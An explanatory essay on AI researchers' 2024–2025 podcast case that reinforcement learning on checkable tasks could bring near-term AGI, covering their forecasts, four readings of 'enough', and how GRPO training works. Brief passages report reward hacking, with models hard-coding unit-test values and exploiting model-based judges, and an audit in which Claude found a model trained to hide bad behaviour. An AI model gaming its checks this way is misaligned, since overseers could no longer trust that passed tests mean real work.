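# The case made by AI lab researchers in 2024–2025 podcasts that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is enough for near-term AGI

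## The interviews, the speakers and the terms they used

In 2024 and 2025, several researchers from leading AI companies argued on podcasts that the industry already had most of what it needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they usually meant a program that can do an office employee's work. They proposed having a language model practise tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, then longer and longer tasks. They expected that within a few years it could take over most jobs done at a screen.

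The fullest statement of the case is *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 interview with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. (RL is reinforcement learning, and LLMs are large language models.) The interviewer was Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long, technical conversations. He had already interviewed both men in March 2024, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, when Douglas still worked at Google DeepMind, and he recorded *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* in May 2024. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, made a closely related argument in June 2025 in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an episode of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast.

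| Date | Speaker | Interviewer | Speaker's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sholto Douglas (Google DeepMind) and Trenton Bricken (Anthropic) | Patel | Douglas: Gemini models, long contexts. Bricken: the internals of models |
| May 2024 | John Schulman (OpenAI) | Patel | Head of post-training |
| May 2025 | Douglas and Bricken (both Anthropic) | Patel | Douglas: scaling RL. Bricken: the internals of models |
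| June 2025 | Bob McGrew (formerly OpenAI) | Sequoia Capital | Former head of research |

### The speakers

Of the four, Douglas has the closest view of the method and probably the largest professional stake in it. His job at Anthropic is to scale reinforcement learning, which means finding out what happens when it uses far more computing power. He had a different focus in 2024, when Patel introduced him by quoting another researcher, Noam Brown. Brown had called Douglas one of the most important people behind Gemini, Google's family of models, after only a year and a half in the field. The conversation then turned to long contexts, meaning large amounts of text that a model can take in at once.

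Bricken works on mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering neural networks to find out what their parts do. He told Patel that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that finds the last digit and one that estimates the sum. He also described a hard cosine problem where the model wrote out a calculation but nothing inside it corresponded to that calculation. This work makes him a good source on whether a model has computed an answer or only produced text that looks like a computation. He is a weaker source on how far reinforcement learning will scale, because his knowledge of it comes from being a well-informed colleague of the people who do it.

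Schulman co-founded OpenAI, led the creation of ChatGPT and co-wrote the paper that introduced PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. He is the most cautious of the four. The subtitle of his episode, which mentions a "plan for 2027 AGI", could easily mislead readers about this, because the date seems to come from a hypothetical. Patel asked him to suppose that AGI arrived the following year. Schulman replied that he did not think it would, and that it "could be two or three years instead". Shortly before, he had said that he would not expect a small gain in coherence over long tasks to be enough for AGI, though he found it hard to say what else would be missing.

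By June 2025 McGrew no longer represented a lab, but his view of the field came from years of working at one. He told Sequoia Capital that when he and his colleagues at OpenAI first looked at GPT-3 in 2020, the next steps already seemed fairly obvious to them: more pre-training, images as well as text, and eventually a model that could use a computer. He thinks that someone looking back from 2035 will see no new fundamental ideas after transformers (the network design behind language models), scaled-up pre-training and reasoning. He added that he rather hoped to be wrong, because that would be more fun.

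Other researchers made similar forecasts that autumn on Matt Turck's MAD Podcast. In his notes to *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), an interview with Douglas, Turck writes that AI might be two to three years from human-level performance on most computer-facing tasks. The guest on *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* (2025) was Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero at Google DeepMind. In the notes to that episode, Turck writes of agents that work a full day by themselves by 2026. In his notes to *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), an interview with Jerry Tworek, then a vice president of research at OpenAI, he only asks whether pre-training plus RL could be the path to AGI. The notes are Turck's paraphrases, written to attract listeners, so they are weaker evidence than the transcripts that Patel and Sequoia published.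 Tworek has since left OpenAI, and according to The Decoder he now holds that AGI will require continuous learning as the primary approach and could arrive by 2029.

### The terms

Every model discussed in these interviews starts with pre-training, which Schulman described to Patel as learning to imitate everything on the web, including code. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that really came next. Bricken pointed out to Patel that this provides a lot of feedback. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, the model gets a usable signal at every token, even when it gave the right one a probability of only 1%.

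The result is a base model, which can produce something like any page on the internet and take on any persona found there, but isn't especially likely to answer a question. The company then turns it into an assistant through post-training, which sometimes takes very little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would say they had sent an email when they had no way to send one. Schulman recalled that around 30 examples of the correct reply were enough to fix this, and that the model also stopped claiming other abilities it lacked, even ones the examples didn't cover.

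The speakers do not all use "post-training" the same way. Schulman means everything after pre-training. McGrew means work on a model's personality, which needs people who understand human nature well. He treats "reasoning" as a separate stage that raises intelligence. His "reasoning" and Douglas's "RL" mean much the same thing, so the two men agree more than their terms suggest.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. An episode is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the final score. It can be as short as one maths problem or as long as an afternoon of programming. The score, or reward, is often sparse. Bricken's example was a game of chess in which the player learns only whether it won. Pre-training corrects the model at every token,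 whereas in reinforcement learning a single score may cover thousands of tokens.

The speakers often mention two kinds of RL, which differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of answers, and the score reflects which ones they prefer. Douglas said that this brought models' outputs closer and closer to what people wanted but didn't necessarily make the models better at anything difficult. He told Patel that people "are actually quite bad judges of what a better answer is" and mentioned that the length of an answer sways them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from checking the model's output, for example against the known answer to a maths problem or with unit tests, which are small programs that test whether a piece of code does what it should.

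Douglas called this second kind of signal clean but immediately qualified this. Models sometimes work out which values a unit test expects and write them straight into the code, which then passes the test without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. "Verifiable" therefore means only that a machine can apply the check, which may still measure the wrong thing.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as opening files, running programs or clicking through a website, and responds to the results. In early 2024, agents were still mostly an aspiration. Bricken recalled that he and Douglas used models only in a chat window at the time, which Douglas described as "copy paste, copy paste, copy paste". By their second interview, both had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can find the files it needs by itself.

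AGI is the loosest of these terms. Patel asked Schulman to picture a colleague who can be told to do something and gets it done. A year later, Douglas's standard was the "drop-in white-collar worker", an AI that can take over an office job as a new hire would. He thought this very likely within two years and close to certain within five. His standard leaves out manual work, because he treats robotics as a separate problem that will be solved later. He worries about a decade or so in which machines do the thinking and people's main advantage is in physical work. McGrew would not commit to the term AGI, and spoke instead of the ideas needed for "more and more intelligence", which might or might not amount to it.

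### What changed between 2024 and 2025

When Patel suggested in March 2024 that agents had not taken off because models could not stay with a long task, Douglas said the problem was reliability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete all ten about 90% of the time. Engineers call this kind of improvement in reliability "adding nines". Douglas hoped then that the next increase in model size might add another nine, and he did not mention reinforcement learning in that answer.

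Two months later, Schulman told Patel that the laboratories still had work to do on training models to carry out whole projects, with RL or by other means. He said most training data had models doing single steps at a time, and he expected large gains from training on longer tasks. He thought there was plenty of easy progress to be made because the area was new, but said it was still hard to get models to do anything coherent over a long stretch.

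In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and training teaches it to make that chain useful. McGrew used multiplication to explain this to Sequoia Capital. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but hardly anyone can do it immediately without a scratch pad, and earlier models had to answer immediately. Models could not learn the missing skill by imitation, because the web contains mostly finished work and very little of the thinking behind it. They had to learn during training which thoughts help. McGrew said OpenAI had been developing the idea since 2021. According to The Decoder, the work became known as Q-Star and Strawberry before its release.

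The people who built o1 were fairly restrained about it. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of an earlier episode with Brown and his colleagues, they considered the model an important step towards AGI, thought the path beyond it unclear, and stressed that it did not beat people or older models at everything. They had also found that performance rose with the computing power used while the model was answering, as well as with the power used to train it, which gave the laboratories a second thing to scale. According to the MAD Podcast, Tworek later described o1 as a technology demonstration that was good at puzzles.

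DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1, an openly available reasoning model, which showed that OpenAI was not the only company that could make the method work. Douglas told Patel that DeepSeek had come so close because every lab was still using relatively little computing power for reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek could use as much as OpenAI had. He expected the gap to widen during the year as the richer companies used more. Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models within months.

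OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Douglas recalled the company announcing that it had used ten times as much computing power for o3 as for o1. McGrew thought the most interesting difference was that o3 could use tools in the middle of its chain of thought, while o1-preview could not. His team had wanted this ability when they were training o1, but did not build and release it until o3. He cited the delay as a sign of how much obvious work was still left to do, and warned that the next steps would be less obvious and slower.

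In May 2025, Patel asked Douglas what had changed since their last conversation. Douglas answered that "RL in language models has finally worked", and said there was now proof of an algorithm that reaches expert human performance "given the right feedback loop". He said this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Models could solve intellectually difficult problems that were short and self-contained, but he could point only to "first stumbling steps" in long stretches of independent work.

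He had also changed his mind about what was holding agents back, and no longer thought it was the missing nines of reliability. In his view, models handled hard problems well when the limits were clear, but struggled when a task was vague, spread over many files, or needed a lot of exploration to identify the problem. Bricken, in the same conversation, still thought agents were held back by the missing nines.

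## Four things "enough" could mean

Someone who answers yes to the question in Patel's title, whether RL and language models are enough for AGI, could mean any of four things. People who expect AGI soon have defended all four, sometimes within minutes, but evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

### 1. AGI needs no new fundamental idea

This is McGrew's claim. In steps, his argument goes like this:

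1. Three ideas account for the progress since 2020: transformers, scaled-up pre-training and reasoning.
2. OpenAI's researchers could already see the outline of that progress when GPT-3 was new.
3. The remaining work consists of scaling and refining the same three ideas.
4. Therefore AGI will not need a fourth.

His interviewers at Sequoia Capital had offered him a slightly different list (pre-training, post-training and reasoning) and asked whether anything else belonged on it. He said nothing did, but he replaced post-training, which he regards as work on personality, with the transformer. In his account, images and other media are part of all three ideas, not a fourth.

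He extrapolates from five years of experience to the next ten, relying on his memory of what seemed obvious in 2020. Reasoning fits this argument least well because, by his own account, OpenAI was only "beginning to make experiments" in 2020 with letting a model compute for longer before it answers. If one of the three components was still an experiment when the roadmap already looked clear, some experiment of today could become a fourth.

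McGrew also gives no date for AGI. His claim that the list of ingredients is complete is compatible with AGI arriving in 2027 or in 2045, and he wouldn't say whether what people have built by 2035 will be AGI or "something different". He expects progress in reasoning to slow as the easy improvements run out, and he pointed out that each big step in pre-training requires a new data centre, which takes years to build.

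The claim would be false if years of scaling failed to produce a necessary ability and a method from outside the list then produced it. It is hard to agree on which methods count as outside. The most likely candidate is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience a model gains while people use it. Ashvin Nair, formerly of OpenAI, discussed it with Latent Space under the heading "The Missing Paradigm Shift", but McGrew could call the same advance a refinement of training. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, disagrees with McGrew more plainly. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he thinks the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that a new age of research follows it.

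### 2. More reinforcement learning will make models general

Douglas made this claim when Patel asked whether it still made sense to talk about a model's general intelligence, given how much better models were at what they had practised.

1. With a good feedback loop, RL brings a model to expert level, on long tasks as well as short ones.
2. The labs can keep increasing both the computing power they spend on RL and the variety of tasks.
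3. Beyond some point, what a model learns from these tasks carries over to work that nobody trained it to do.
4. Therefore more RL on more varied tasks will produce general ability.

Douglas supported the third premise with an analogy. In the days of GPT-2, a small model did much better at a task if it had been trained specifically for it. By GPT-4, a single model trained on a wide enough variety of text did better than the small specialists. He told Patel that RL was "pretty much the same story playing out", and that the move from specialists to generalists would be "extremely obvious soon". McGrew similarly called intelligence a "thin" problem, meaning that a gain in one area spreads to all the others, and said that work on maths improves a model's legal reasoning.

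The best example in the interview was a version of Claude that Bricken had equipped with his team's tools for looking inside models. Colleagues had trained another model to behave badly in a hidden way, and Claude found the behaviour without help. Douglas pointed out that nobody had used RL to teach Claude that job, but he also described the job as a mixture of science, language and coding, all of which Claude had practised. Claude was therefore combining skills it already had, which is easier than applying them in an unfamiliar field. In Bricken's own, more modest example, models trained on harder problems learn to abandon a bad line of thought and try another, but he thought this habit was "not generalizing incredibly well" yet.

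Whether such skills spread to messier work is still disputed. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* lists disappointment on this point as one reason forecasts lengthened during 2025. A lab could test the claim by keeping some kinds of work out of training entirely and tracking scores on them as it multiplies the amount of RL it does. If those scores stayed flat while scores on the practised tasks rose, the claim would be refuted and Douglas's analogy with GPT-4 would fail.

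### 3. Present methods can automate office work one task at a time

Douglas and Bricken offered this as a fallback, in case progress stopped and models never became general.

1. With a good feedback loop, RL brings a model to expert level, on long tasks as well as short ones.
2. Office jobs divide into tasks for which a lab can collect data and build a feedback loop.
3. Doing so costs less than the salaries of the people who do the work now.
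4. A system that can do every task in a job can do the job.
5. Therefore present methods can automate office work, even without further progress.

Bricken said this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that the "current suite of algorithms are sufficient" if the labs had enough of the right kinds of data. He considered the cost trivial compared with the wages at stake.

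The claim depends heavily on what counts as "the right kinds of data". When Patel asked whether he meant recordings of everything people do at work, Douglas described a range of possibilities. If a lab could pre-train on "every screen in America", it could then set tasks with distant but easily judged goals, such as building a website that works and that people like. A lab with only today's internet would have to reward much smaller steps, which he called slow and painful. He didn't say how much data would be enough, so a defender of the claim could blame almost any failure on the labs not having collected the right data yet.

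Neither man stated the fourth premise, that a job is the sum of its tasks, and Patel attacked it within two weeks. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) quoted Bricken's version of the claim and estimated that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected models to do many of a job's subtasks fairly well but still be unable to work as employees, because they could not build an understanding of the firm. The claim would be false if a model succeeded at every task in an occupation with plentiful data and clear feedback, and employers still couldn't hand over the job.

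### 4. Reinforcement learning only has to automate AI research

The last claim is the most indirect, because it allows that present methods may lack something important.

1. With a good feedback loop, RL brings a model to expert level, on long tasks as well as short ones.
2. AI research has a good feedback loop, because a number shows whether a change improved the model.
3. A model trained on this research could discover whatever present methods lack, including a better way of learning.
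4. Therefore people only have to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will do the rest.

Douglas supplied the second premise. He told Patel that machine-learning research is "one of the easier things to RL on", at least once a model is capable enough, because the question is "Did the loss go down?", where the loss measures how badly a model predicts. He also thought a model could speed up research without much insight of its own. Noam Shazeer, a widely admired designer of language models, thinks about 5% of his ideas work. Even so, Douglas said, having Shazeer at a hundred times his normal speed would be "kind of wild". Patel replied that Shazeer probably lacks the computing power to test all the ideas he already has.

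Douglas did not draw the full conclusion or base his forecast on it. Patel attributes it to people who expect a takeoff within five years, and he rejects it in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). These people imagine millions of copies of an "automated Ilya", named after Sutskever, working out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. His objection is strong if solving the problem requires the kind of learning the model lacks, but weaker if trying many ideas quickly can be enough, as Douglas's remarks about Shazeer suggest.

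According to Chiang's notes on an interview with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company's target dates for this route are September 2026 for a system at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a fully automated researcher. The claim would fail if automated researchers took over a lab's experiments and the missing ability still did not appear.

### Which premises the claims share

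| Premise | No new idea | General ability | Task by task | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with good feedback reaches expert level, on long tasks too | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Trained skills carry over to untrained work | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed within research |
| A job is the sum of tasks that a lab can train | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
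| Nobody has to find a new fundamental idea | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

In May 2025 the premise in the first row was only half established, since Douglas claimed proof for short problems but not for long tasks. Patel asked him why language models were any closer to AGI than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games and also seemed to have many of the right ingredients. Douglas answered that a two-player game with nothing hidden suits RL unusually well. Real work is harder to score, and a program has to know something about language and the world before it can earn its first reward there. Pre-training gives language models this knowledge, which AlphaZero lacked. This explains why RL can begin on office tasks, but it doesn't show how far RL will get on tasks that last a week.

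Labs could succeed in automating work task by task even if their models never became generally capable. Suppose nothing a model learns about insurance claims helps it with payroll, so a lab builds separate training for each, and for ten thousand other tasks. If the lab could afford this, and if jobs really are the sum of their tasks, most office work would be automated. The model would still fail at an occupation invented the following year until somebody trained it for that one too.

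Douglas moved between the two claims when Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes by the end of 2026, including deciding which purchases were business expenses. Douglas said it would "if someone cares about it", meaning if somebody at a lab did RL on interpreting the tax code. Patel was surprised that a model would still need special training for this. Anyone who believes in general ability should be surprised too, since a general model ought to manage a tax return without such training.

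Patel later turned this tension into a dilemma. The labs pay for simulated workplaces that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argued, this work is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. The argument is weaker against Douglas, whose analogy was that GPT-4 became general because its training covered so many things. RL on thousands of narrow office tasks might make a model general in the same way. A lab could also teach Excel because customers will pay for it now. Patel's argument works better against someone who expects a humanlike learner within a year or two and cites the spending on Excel lessons as evidence.

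### How confident the speakers were

While advising governments on how to prepare, Douglas said the world was "almost guaranteed" to get at least a drop-in white-collar worker within five years, by May 2030, and admitted that this was a strong statement. He thought it "very likely in two", by May 2027. He added that on a grand scale the difference between the two dates hardly mattered.

"Overdetermined" suggests several routes, each sufficient by itself. Douglas did have a second route, which was to train task by task if general ability didn't arrive, but both routes depend on RL working for long tasks. If the chance of that were 80%, for instance, adding more routes that depend on it couldn't raise the overall chance above 80%. His five-year figure therefore makes sense only if he was already nearly certain that RL would work for long tasks, the claim for which he had the least evidence.

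A year earlier, Schulman had been much less sure that long tasks were the last obstacle. Patel asked him whether models would reach human level as soon as training on long tasks made them coherent for long periods. Schulman said such training "might go quite far", but he expected "other miscellaneous deficits" to leave models stuck or make their decisions worse than a person's. He suggested these might include taste and handling ambiguity, and said that the models of the time also struggled to think hard or pay attention to what people asked of them. He mentioned more mundane barriers too, such as whether a model could use the necessary software, but didn't expect those to last.

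His dates were nevertheless close to Douglas's. The two or three years he gave for AGI meant 2026 or 2027, and he agreed it was reasonable to plan for it coming very soon. When Patel asked for his median estimate of when AI would replace him in his own job, he said "maybe five years", or about 2029. These answers are consistent if he took two or three years seriously as a possibility but five was closer to his best guess. Leading research at OpenAI is also harder than most office work, so his best guess for an ordinary job may have been earlier. He and Douglas disagreed more about how much they could claim to know about what was missing than about when AI would do office work.

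### An accountant who cannot learn a client's habits

Suppose a firm buys a system that does everything in an accountant's job description as well as an experienced accountant. It reconciles the bank statements, prepares the accounts and files the tax returns. But it can't learn a new client's habits. One client always puts family holidays on the company card and pays the money back at the end of the quarter. The system asks about the holiday charges, gets the explanation, and asks again three months later.

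The system has automated accountancy by the standard of listed tasks, but not by Douglas's own standard of a drop-in worker, because a new employee who asked the same question every quarter would not keep the job. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, uses a similar standard. He describes an agent as something like "an employee or an intern that you would hire", in a passage Willison highlighted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel's definition of AGI at the end of 2025 was stricter because it required the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

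The firm might still let most of its accountants go and keep two or three who know the clients to check what the system produces. Most of the working hours would then be automated, although no accountant's job would be automated in full. A forecast about "white-collar work" could therefore be right about hours but wrong about whole jobs, which is one reason Patel and his guests can look at the same model and disagree about how close it is.

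Letting the system keep notes would solve at least part of this problem. McGrew said that knowing his portfolio, aims and appetite for risk lets his financial adviser use skills she already has, but doesn't make her better at her profession. A client's holidays are the same kind of fact, and one line in a file would cover them. But McGrew also observed that many people can't explain how they do their jobs. They can give examples, but they don't follow any single procedure, and often their managers don't know what they do either. He has invested in Distyl, a company that uses AI to interview workers and turn their answers into something a model can carry out. If he is right about how little people can explain, the accountant's job description was incomplete, and some of what the firm's people know about its clients would never reach the file.

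Douglas left open whether notes would be sufficient or whether a model would have to change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for each user. In May 2025 he said the labs had tried only notes. He later predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel had expected slower progress. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032. He therefore expected roughly four years in which AI could do the taxes without being able to learn on the job that well. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still treated continual learning as something to come, and still doubted that AI could do whole jobs as well as people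 while it carried only written notes between sessions.

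## How reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards works

Three of the four claims depend on the premise that RL brings a model to expert level wherever the feedback is good. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows what it needs before it can start. The speakers' companies keep most details private, so the fullest public account is DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that went straight from pre-training to RL. OpenAI's early reasoning models seem to have had similar training. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team there, says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that o1-preview and even o3 were optimised mainly for tasks with answers that are easy to check.

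### One training step

A single step of R1-Zero's training went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 attempts in all. A template told it to reason first and then give an answer. The model picks each token at random according to its probability, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scored every attempt. For maths, it compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place such as a box, with the known answer. For programming, it ran the code on a set of test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.
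3. The training procedure compared each attempt's score with the average for the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The procedure adjusted the model's weights to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

The next step used the adjusted model and new questions. After 10,400 steps, the average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training included no worked solutions, and the scoring program did not assess how the model reached its answers. The attempts grew much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model went back over its work. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since nothing in the reward discouraged that.

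### The policy gradient and GRPO

Write π(y | q) for the probability that the model gives the answer y to the question q. This is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y. Write r for the reward, which is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training tries to maximise the average reward, J, over questions and sampled answers:

J = E[ r(q, y) ]

Ordinary neural-network training would ask how J changes with a small change in each weight, but a unit test either passes or fails, so the check itself has no slope to follow. The policy gradient gets around this by following the slope of the model's own probabilities:

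∇J = E[ r(q, y) · ∇ log π(y | q) ]

Here ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights. The procedure samples answers and raises the probability of each one in proportion to its reward. It requires only a way to produce answers and score them, so the same method can work for a maths problem, a program or a game.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula raises the probability of every correct answer by the same amount, however easy the question was. Subtracting a baseline, the model's usual score on that question, from the reward gives the advantage. Using the advantage in place of the reward makes the estimate much less noisy without changing its average direction.

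PPO, the algorithm from the paper Schulman co-wrote, estimates the baseline with a second neural network, usually about as large as the model itself. That network has to predict the final score from a half-finished answer, which is especially hard when the model may later retract what it has written. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same question:

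Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The simplest form of GRPO, given in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), then changes the weights to increase the average of Aᵢ · log π(yᵢ | q) over the group. The full version also limits how far a single batch can shift the probabilities and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

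Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give these values:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
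|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to score |

When only one of the eight attempts succeeds, that attempt is reinforced most strongly, which helps the model build on something it can only just do. When all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight succeed, so a problem stops being useful for training once the model has mastered it.

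### Why the model must sometimes succeed first

Douglas told Patel that a model can't learn this way unless some of its attempts earn a reward. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success only 0.8% of the time (1 − 0.999⁸). On average, the model would go through about 125 groups, or a thousand attempts, for each group it learned from.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success in a group of 8 | Chance of a success in a group of 64 |
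|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model would score roughly 0.1% by guessing. A lucky guess would also reinforce the faulty reasoning that came before it. Larger groups of attempts help, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, but every extra attempt takes computing power, especially on long tasks.

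Researchers have since measured how much this matters. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems even with 16 attempts at each, which left many training problems in what the paper calls the "dead zone". *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared versions of a model saved during training and found that those that failed every attempt at more problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. That doesn't prove that the missing signal held them back, because a weak model fails more problems anyway. *GanitLLM* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It trained a model on maths in Bengali with ordinary GRPO and with a version that ordered the problems by difficulty. On the harder of two test sets, ordinary GRPO stagnated while the ordered version kept improving.

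A lab can help a model learn from problems it always fails by starting it on easier ones or by giving it the first part of a correct solution to finish. *Max Out GRPO Signal* found that giving partial solutions made many of these problems learnable. Somebody has to supply the easier problems or partial solutions, however. Douglas told Patel that labs can spend money on people's time, to break a task into steps or reward partial progress, or on computing power, to "just keep letting the monkey hit the typewriter". He wouldn't say where the labs stood on this choice.

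*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems that a model got wrong on all of its first eight attempts, and argues that training can still teach the model to solve such problems. The model's real chance of success on some of them may have been 2% or 5%, and skills it learns from other problems can raise that chance. Training therefore requires only that the model initially succeed at something close enough to the task, which is easier than succeeding at the task itself.

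### Where the first successes come from

Pre-training lets language models succeed at some tasks from the start of RL. Douglas said the RL learning curves in papers from around 2017 stayed "flat, flat, flat" while a program learned the basic mechanics of its world, then shot up when it found the easy rewards. He thought language models skipped the flat part because they could already do some of the basic tasks. Bricken made the same point about RLHF, saying that before GPT-3 or GPT-4, models couldn't write coherently enough for people to tell them what they liked.

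DeepSeek's results support this. Guo and colleagues write that the base model had been trained on so much maths and code that it could produce plausible solutions, and RL could then identify and strengthen the good ones. The model's starting score of 15.6% on the AIME is about 150 times what random guessing would achieve. If every attempt at a problem had a 15.6% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time.

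When the team tried the same training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The team concluded that RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, and what the model has already learned seems to matter as well. The team also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialist maths model the same size as the smaller of those two models, and it reached 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version.

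DeepSeek's pre-training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero's base model could have picked up some of its reasoning from them. The Qwen experiment avoids this problem because Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have copied a reasoning model.

### How much a score can teach

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information. In R1-Zero's training, that verdict could cover an answer of up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536, whereas pre-training corrects the model at every token. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces mistakes in attempts that reach the right answer and discourages good steps in attempts that fail. These errors tend to average out because good steps appear more often in successful answers, but this takes many attempts.

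Patel objected that people often learn more from failing at a maths problem than from reading about maths, whereas models get "no signal from failure". This isn't quite right for GRPO, which lowers the probability of a failed attempt's tokens if another attempt at the same problem succeeded. But the model gets no information about where it went wrong. Bricken replied that people need feedback too. As a student, he would be lost in a proof until a teaching assistant showed him which step was wrong.

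A lab could try to provide that kind of help by scoring each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried this and gave it up as impractical. It found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct. When another model did the judging, the model in training learned to exploit it.

Next-token prediction has a different weakness. It rewards a model for matching the text, including its mistakes and omissions. Guo and colleagues argue that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn. A reward for the correct answer gives the model much less information to learn from, but it can favour a method that nobody has written down. Bricken told Patel that some form of RL could in principle replace all of pre-training, though he allowed that pre-training is presumably more efficient.

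RLHF shares most of its mathematics with RLVR. The show notes for Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, a 2025 interview with Josh McGrath of OpenAI, describe both as policy-gradient methods that differ in how far one can trust the reward. The notes also credit GRPO with a shift towards answers that can be checked, but the algorithm is separate from the source of the reward. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments took their rewards from another trained model, and DeepSeek used rule-based checks for R1-Zero. The choice of algorithm may matter less than the source of the reward, since a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO in DeepSeek's own comparison on a set of maths problems.

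The biases Douglas mentioned, such as a preference for longer answers, are a practical problem for anyone who trains on preferences. When DeepSeek later trained R1 to be a helpful assistant, it built a reward model from 66,000 pairs of answers. It had another model compare each pair four times, shuffled the order of the answers, and kept the preferred answers about as long as the rejected ones overall. Even then, it used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them. Most office work is harder to check than a maths problem but less subjective than a matter of taste, and labs have since tried to score it with rubrics, or lists of marking criteria.

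### The comparison with AlphaZero

Douglas also uses the need for early successes to answer a historical objection that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had raised with Patel in April 2025. Erdil and Besiroglu had previously worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI and had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and in which Patel is an investor. Erdil didn't expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until around 2045, while Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner.

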